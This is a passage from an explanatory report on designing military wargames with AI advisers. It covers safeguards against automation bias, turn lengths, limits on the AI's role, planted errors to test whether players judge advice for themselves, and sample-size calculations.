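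The closest experimental evidence is discouraging. In the chatbot experiment, the group that had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warnings or with warnings alone. But each group had only about 30 people, and responding to a warning is different from justifying one's own decision, so the experiment is only weak evidence against Talbert's idea.

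A more serious risk is that these measures become routine. Talbert warns that "ritualized compliance" can make them ineffective, and that a written reason has value only where commanders treat justification as a professional duty. *Who Does What?* cites findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, as well as alert fatigue among physicians. By the tenth order, a blue player may just copy the adviser's first reason. A facilitator could ask for a written reason only when a decision can't be undone, and require it to include a fact the adviser did not mention.

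Even if the sentence never improves a decision, it is useful in a wargame because it gives analysts the players' reasoning before anyone knows how the turn came out. Hindsight may strongly influence the reasons players give in a debriefing.

Bringing in a second person takes more resources. Where there are enough people, Talbert wants one person to find targets with the AI's help and another to authorise the strike, as American forces already tend to do with targets that come up during an operation. In a wargame, one blue player could question the adviser about routes while the commander studies the chart without seeing the adviser's ranking. Because they work at the same time, the commander loses only the minutes spent hearing the player's case, but the team has one fewer person for other tasks. For small units, Talbert would accept a short mental break or a quick second check.

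He offers no experimental evidence for this, and the benefit depends on what the first person passes on. If the player tells the commander only about the southern route, the commander is back in the triage trap, this time with a colleague doing the filtering.

### Arguing with the adviser

Players might think harder if they had to debate the plan. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an early system for this, called Deliberative AI. They asked 153 people admitted to American graduate programmes to predict whether other applicants would receive an offer. Each person judged four difficult cases, on which the AI was right only half the time.

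One group worked alone. A second made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The third group rated how much each part of the application, such as grades or recommendation letters, helped or hurt the applicant. They then saw the AI's ratings and discussed the differences with it in a chat.

| | Alone | Explained advice | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
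| Median time per decision | 23 s | 33 s | 236 s |
| Correct decisions | Between the other two | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was right | | 29% | 32% |

Discussion led to significantly more correct decisions than explained advice did, but not significantly more than working alone. The gain came from cases where the AI was wrong. It amounted to about a third of an extra correct decision over four cases, and discussion took seven times as long.

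The group with explained advice had also answered before seeing it, so answering first was not enough to prevent many errors. But the 65% figure overstates how often people gave in to the AI, because it includes people whose first answer was already wrong.

The experiment can't show that the arguing itself helped, because people in the discussion group also broke the decision into parts and spent far longer on it. They barely moved towards the AI's estimates, giving them a median weight of 0.085, compared with 0.538 for explained advice. Ignoring an adviser does no harm when it is right half the time but would if it were more reliable, and Ma and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for a more accurate AI.

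The conversations did help 15 of the 48 people in the discussion group notice real biases in the AI's opinions, such as marking applicants down for coming from Asia. A blue player might similarly discover that the adviser ignores reports from civilians.

The AI could change its mind too. Ma and colleagues calculated its new opinion on each point as:

new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − U + S)

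Here U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is a score for the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the adviser estimates that the mine report should lower the convoy's chances by 10 percentage points, and a player estimates 50. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the adviser changes its estimate to 30. The same rule would let a player with a bad argument talk the adviser out of a correct warning if the scoring program gave the argument a high score for being forceful. Eleven participants thought the AI changed its opinions too much, and 13 weren't sure why it changed them.

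Language models have improved greatly since 2024 and would now argue better, but they might also be harder to resist. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people took much longer to respond when the AI's explanations were extremely persuasive, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. A 236-second discussion fits easily into an hour-long turn but would leave only 64 seconds of a 5-minute turn for everything else.

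### Making the answer wait

If advice arrives too quickly for players to form their own view, the interface could delay it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a GPT-4o assistant that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Half the tasks involved creating something, such as a slogan, and half involved giving advice, for example to a friend considering a career change. Each person did three tasks of one kind, with the same delay throughout and no deadline.

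The delay did not significantly change how often people sent requests or copied the AI's text, but people rated the AI as more thoughtful after longer waits. On a seven-point scale, its thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. People also found the answers more useful at 9 seconds than at 2, but that difference was smaller and could easily be chance, since the survey included seven separate ratings.

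Tan and colleagues measured behaviour and perception but did not score the final answers, so their results can't show whether a delay makes people think better. The same model wrote all the answers, yet 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Blue might therefore trust a bad plan more because it took 20 seconds to appear.

Only five people said they had used the wait to think, either by planning their next request or by rereading the instructions, and all five had 9-second delays. However, Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-framed delays helped people tell good advice from bad, so a pause may work better when people have something to do during it. Hiding the AI's plan until players have recorded their own choice gives them a pause and a task to do in it.

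Delays also add up. If each answer took 20 seconds, a team that asked five questions would spend 100 seconds waiting, a third of a 5-minute turn. Tan and colleagues also warn that an artificial pause can deceive people into believing the AI is thinking. A facilitator can avoid this by telling players that the pause is deliberate and explaining its purpose.

### Two safeguards in a five-minute turn

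Suppose the blue team has a 5-minute turn. Its players must record a choice before seeing the AI adviser's plan and give a one-sentence reason before approving anything. The adviser writes its plan while the players are choosing, so they never wait for it.

The graduate admissions experiment gives rough times for small decisions. People took 23 seconds alone and 33 seconds when they answered first and then considered the AI's advice, which suggests that considering the advice took about 10 seconds. Typing a 15-word reason at 45 words a minute takes another 20 seconds, for a total of 53 seconds. The other times in the table are assumptions, including the 5 minutes to judge a full plan and the 15 minutes to write one from the earlier convoy example.

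| What blue decides | Own choice | Judging the advice | Reason | Total | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small matters | 115 s | 50 s | 100 s | 265 s | −0.13 |
| Six small matters | 138 s | 60 s | 120 s | 318 s | 0.06 |
| Which port, with a short AI plan | 60 s | 220 s | 20 s | 300 s | 0 |
| Which port, with a full AI plan | 60 s | 300 s | 20 s | 380 s | 0.21 |
| Its own complete plan, then the AI's | 900 s | 300 s | 20 s | 1,220 s | 0.75 |

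The team has time to follow the rules for five small decisions but not six. For a single large decision, the rules take 80 seconds, so they fit only if the team can study the AI's plan in the remaining 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If the team spends a minute arguing over the wording of its reason, that limit falls to 3 minutes.

The full AI plan was already slightly too long for this turn, with a pressure of 0.03 before the safeguards. To follow both rules and still finish on time, players will have to save 80 seconds elsewhere. They would most likely spend less time checking the plan, so a safeguard meant to prevent careless approval would make approval more careless.

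If the director doesn't lengthen the turn, the team can shorten the safeguards. Each player could type only "north" or "south", which takes about 5 seconds, and the commander could give the reason after the clock stops. This would cut the total to 305 seconds. A reason given after the decision may be partly an excuse for it, but hindsight won't influence it if the commander writes it before the adjudicator announces what happened to the convoy.

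## Setting turn lengths, roles and tests in a game

A blue team that can't apply its safeguards within a 5-minute turn needs a longer one, which the game's organiser can provide. The organiser also decides what the AI may do, how players learn to use it, and what the analysts record.

### Turns that follow the players

The simplest rule is to set the length of a turn by the time people need to judge their options, and not to shorten it when the software gets faster. In the convoy example, getting and judging three AI plans takes just over 15 minutes, and recording a first choice and a reason takes another 80 seconds. A 20-minute turn leaves about three and a half minutes for argument.

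The organiser can measure the judging time in a rehearsal. Suppose five test teams with no deadline take 11, 13, 14, 17 and 22 minutes. A turn set at the average, 15.4 minutes, would be too short for two of the teams and put the slowest under a time pressure of 0.3. A 22-minute turn would give every team enough time, but the fastest would sit idle for half of it. Timing the teams is safer than asking them how long they took, because people underestimate how long they take with AI.

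Wargame designers already tie turn length to the speed of command. *Chapter 5* of a guide to wargame design explains the one-hour turns in Imperial Bayonets, a game of 19th-century battles. An order sent on foot or horseback took about an hour to reach a subordinate, so each turn covers one decision, from when the order is given to when it takes effect.

Flashpoint Campaigns, a computer wargame about a Warsaw Pact invasion of West Germany in 1989, has a similar interval in its rules. Goodman and colleagues write that players give orders to all their units and then watch 15 to 30 simulated minutes unfold without being able to intervene. According to C4ISRNET's *Flashpoint Campaigns* (2026), the wait represents the time a headquarters needs to collect information, decide and pass on orders. NATO might wait 14 minutes and the Soviets 23, which would give NATO eight chances to change its opening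 orders in two hours of fighting and the Soviets five. Electronic warfare and damage to headquarters make the wait longer.

The clock stops while a player writes orders, so the wait limits how often players can intervene but not how long they can think each time. A similar rule in the blockade game would remove one reason to rush, because a team that approved its adviser's plan in two minutes couldn't act any sooner than a team that argued for 20 minutes.

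The quicker side doesn't always win in Flashpoint Campaigns. In C4ISRNET's article, the president of the company that designed the game recalls a former Warsaw Pact officer who followed strict Soviet-style doctrine and won. If the first plan is good enough, he explained, it needs little adjustment and the long waits hardly matter.

### A slow game about a fast war

One objection to long turns is that they misrepresent modern war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that AI tools can reduce hours or days of work to seconds. They also want to use AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle in which American forces plan each day's air sorties. Officers who always have 20 quiet minutes in a game might be unprepared for a real headquarters, and the game's sponsor wouldn't see the mistakes they would make in a hurry.

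Part of this objection is easy to answer, since a game can represent a war in which orders take effect within seconds and still stop the clock while people decide. Faster staff work doesn't have to rush the commander either. If AI cut the 72-hour cycle by two-thirds, the planners would still have a whole day. But a slow game leaves out the deadline stress that comes with some real decisions.

The organiser can deal with this by running the same scenario at two speeds, giving some teams 20 minutes per turn and others 5, with the same situation report and advice. If both sets of teams chose the same port for the same reasons, the shorter turns would have had little effect on their decision. If the hurried teams overlooked the mine report, the sponsor would know that this decision also needs more time in a real operation.

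Using each team twice would halve the number of teams needed, but players who had lost ships to mines would look for mines the second time. The organiser would need a second version of the game with different facts, and half the teams would have to start with the fast game. Even then, the hurried pace might carry over into the slow game, as it seemed to in the alien experiment. In a training game, where a clean comparison matters less, it makes sense to play the slow game first, so that players know what a proper check involves before they attempt one in five minutes.

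The organiser could also let players trade supplies for time. Blue could give up half a day's food for ten more minutes of deliberation, and the organiser would learn which decisions the players thought were worth the delay. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that the speed and number of decisions should depend on the risk and on how good the decision process is. They also cite a rule attributed to General Colin Powell that a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide, but may be too late after waiting for more than 70%.

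### What the AI may do

Some games work better without an AI adviser. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, RAND game designers Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney suggest that organisers ask whether experts already understand the topic and whether a tested way of gaming it exists. They consider AI fairly safe for familiar topics, because people can check its results against other work. The risk is greatest when a new kind of game explores a poorly understood problem.

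They also ask whether the sponsor wants to know what players did or why they did it. AI can help analyse the moves, but if players use it during the game, the sponsor may learn more about how people deal with machines than about the problem being studied. That is a good reason to leave the AI adviser out of a game about blockades, but not out of a game meant to study how people deal with AI advice. Their low opinion of language models, published in 2025, is out of date, but their advice to use AI where someone can check the results still holds.

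An AI can also take part without advising anyone. Atkinson (2026), in *Decision-Forcing Under Generative Coherence*, worries that a model's fluent account of a situation makes people settle on one interpretation too soon. In Atkinson's design, the AI helps to write a scenario full of unresolved tensions, and a human game master presents it to the players, who make a decision they can't take back. The AI then narrates the consequences, while the game master rules on escalation and the use of force. The AI may not recommend actions, rank options or claim authority.

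In the blockade game, this AI could write that a freighter's captain refuses to sail without news of the mines, but it couldn't tell blue which port to use. Its speed would shorten the wait between turns without affecting the time players have to deliberate. It could still influence their decisions through its descriptions. If it described the minefield vividly and the northern route in half a sentence, it would more or less be making a recommendation, so a person would have to check the text for this kind of slant.

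Atkinson tried the design with three seminar groups of second-year students, who played the founders of a business for one round a week over five weeks. The students reported moderate confidence and said they had learned "a little". One group felt more uncertainty and pressure, while another felt rather detached. No group had an AI that gave recommendations, so the trial can't show whether banning such recommendations protects players' judgement.

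*Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes a training game, not yet built, in which a separate program keeps track of units, supplies and time, so the language model can describe the situation but can't change it. The game can also run in fixed phases of analysis, decision, execution and evaluation. An organiser could switch off the adviser during the analysis phase so that players study the problem before getting advice.

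An organiser who gives players AI advisers has to choose how many. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make 50 predictions each, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five advisers brought no further gain.

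In the income task, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer 21% of the time when all three advisers wrongly disagreed with them, and 60% of the time when only two did. Some of that difference may come from the cases themselves, because a profile that misleads all three advisers may well make a person doubt a correct answer too. Still, an organiser who gives the blue team several advisers should show the players where the advisers disagree instead of merging their answers into one plan.

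### Conditions and training

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2025 that commanders who use AI advice in real operations specify when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a system. It also recommended that they train and examine the system's operators, certify units regularly, and record errors and harm. Probasco and colleagues add that a commander should be able to withdraw the system when conditions change. Neither publication tests whether its recommendations improve decisions.

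Most of these measures are easy to adapt to a game. The organiser could allow the AI adviser to plan routes and escorts but not to recommend opening fire, and could switch it off in any turn for which it has no weather data. Players could start with a practice turn in which the adviser makes a mistake and the facilitator shows them how to find it. Probasco and colleagues want training to combine study with experience, and a wargame is an inexpensive way to provide the experience.

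The organiser can also control how the adviser expresses a forecast. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of cases where observers had seen certain warning signs. The longer version takes a few more seconds to read, but players can then check whether those signs are present now.

### Planting wrong advice

To test whether players still decide for themselves, the organiser needs to know when the advice is wrong, and the surest way is to plant some errors in it. Players should be able to catch each error using evidence they already have. For example, the adviser might recommend sending the convoy through a channel despite the fishermen's report about it. If a plan fails because of a storm nobody could have foreseen, the failure doesn't show whether players judged the advice for themselves.

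The advice should come from a script, because a live model might recommend the southern port to one team and the northern port to the next. Turn Zero recommends deciding in advance who will check the AI's output and what they will check it against. With a script, that person can finish checking before the players arrive.

Teams' situations also diverge as they play. By the third turn, one blue team may have lost its escorts while another has opened the port, so the same recommendation could be wrong for the first and right for the second. The organiser can return every team to the same position at the start of each turn, but players will then care less about the consequences of their decisions.

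A full test of the adviser's speed would need four groups of teams.

| AI adviser | Length of turn | What a comparison with the first row tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plan after 20 seconds | 20 min | |
| Same plan after 10 minutes | 20 min | The speed of the advice |
| Plan after 20 seconds | 5 min | The length of the turn |
| None | 20 min | Having an adviser at all |

Teams without AI have no advice to accept or reject, but they show how often players make the same mistakes on their own. Suppose 18% of the teams with AI follow a wrong recommendation to go south. If 15% of the teams without AI also go south, the advice has done little harm. If none of them do, the advice probably explains nearly all the mistakes.

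Planted errors can embarrass players. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, some players refuse to make any decision because they fear being judged for a wrong one. The organiser can warn every team beforehand that the adviser sometimes makes mistakes, without saying when, and promise not to report individual results to players' superiors. The warning will probably make players more careful than they would be at work, so the test may underestimate how often they accept bad advice.

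### Counting mistakes in both directions

If each team records a choice before seeing the advice, analysts can calculate how often teams keep a right answer when the AI is wrong and how often they change a wrong answer when the AI is right. Tsuchiya and Baba measured both rates. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the share of wrong advice people accepted and the share of right advice they rejected.

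Suppose blue teams make 50 decisions and the adviser is wrong in 15 of them. The teams' first choice was right in 10 of those 15, and they abandoned it 3 times, so they accepted wrong advice in 30% of those 10 decisions. The adviser was right in the other 35 decisions. The teams' first choice was wrong in 12 of these, and they kept it 6 times, so they rejected right advice in 50% of those 12. In the remaining 23, the teams and the adviser agreed on the right answer. Counting these as rejected advice, as the West Point study seems to have done, would raise the rejection rate to 83%.

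Both rates depend heavily on the task. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, people with a single adviser kept 49% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. In the task of predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, the figure was 73%, although the adviser was just as accurate. A wargame therefore needs its own comparison group rather than a normal rate taken from a laboratory study.

Recording a first choice also makes players think before they see the advice, which changes the behaviour the analysts want to measure. To avoid this, the organiser can skip the first choice and compare the final decisions of teams with AI to those of teams without it.

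The software can also log how long each decision takes and which reports the players open. A team that approves the southern route in 40 seconds without opening the mine report has almost certainly not checked the plan. A long discussion is harder to interpret, since the players may have been discussing the departure time. Tsuchiya and Baba made people select the factors the AI had given as reasons, which at least confirmed that they had read the advice.

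### Explaining the choice without the screen

In the debriefing, the facilitator can switch off the adviser's display and ask the players to explain their decision. Useful questions are ones that the adviser's text didn't answer:

- What was the best argument for the other port?
- Which report did you trust least, and why?
- What news would have made you change the plan?

A player who says "the food would have run out before we could sweep the channel" has understood the choice, even if the idea came from the adviser, while one who remembers only that the southern route was "optimal" probably hasn't. Analysts can score the answers against a list prepared before the game, ideally without knowing which group the player was in. Some people forget their reasons or explain them badly, so the scores are more useful when analysts compare them with those of teams without AI.

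Players should answer separately, because a confident commander can supply reasons for a whole team and some players, as Turn Zero mentions, go quiet when their boss is sitting next to them. Turn Zero also describes players dismissing an enemy move with "that would never happen" as one of the more useful things to come out of a game, provided someone writes it down. When blue dismisses its own adviser's warning this way, the remark may explain more than the logged time does.

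### How many teams a test needs

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether shorter turns make players accept more wrong advice, and expects the rate to rise from 9% to 18%. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them in a wargame. The usual test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and aims for an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of decisions in each group is then:

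n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.09 × 0.91 + 0.18 × 0.82] ÷ (0.18 − 0.09)² ≈ 223

The formula assumes the decisions are independent, but a team that trusts its adviser once will probably trust it again. If each team faces m wrong recommendations and the correlation between decisions in the same team is r, the organiser must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten wrong recommendations per team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. That makes about 424 decisions, or 43 teams, in each group.

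| Wrong recommendations per team | Teams per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 223 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 50 | 27 |

Making the game longer soon stops reducing the number of teams needed. At a correlation of 0.1, the organiser will need at least 23 teams per group, however many decisions each team makes. If the correlation is 0.3 and each team receives ten wrong recommendations, the organiser will need 83 teams per group.

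Only wrong recommendations count towards these totals. An adviser that is right 70% of the time has to give about 33 recommendations to be wrong ten times. At one decision per 20-minute turn, that would take 11 hours of play, so each turn would have to include several smaller decisions.

Two groups of 43 teams make 86 teams, or 430 people if each team has five players. Testing all four groups in the earlier table would take 172 teams. CSIS had 29 players in its pair of games. Goodman and colleagues write that the largest planning games involve tens to hundreds of participants, but that organisers can usually run a game with human players only a few times. Global 21 had enough people for 86 teams, but it was a single game.

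NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames by themselves are poorly suited to producing numbers, and that trying to produce them can distract from the players' decisions. An organiser with four teams would do better to study their reasons closely than to compare percentages. Detecting a larger effect, such as the rise from 41% to 59% in the alien experiment, would take only 23 teams per group on the same assumptions, or 46 in all. *Human vs. Machine* recruited 48 teams of experts, although each made only two moves.
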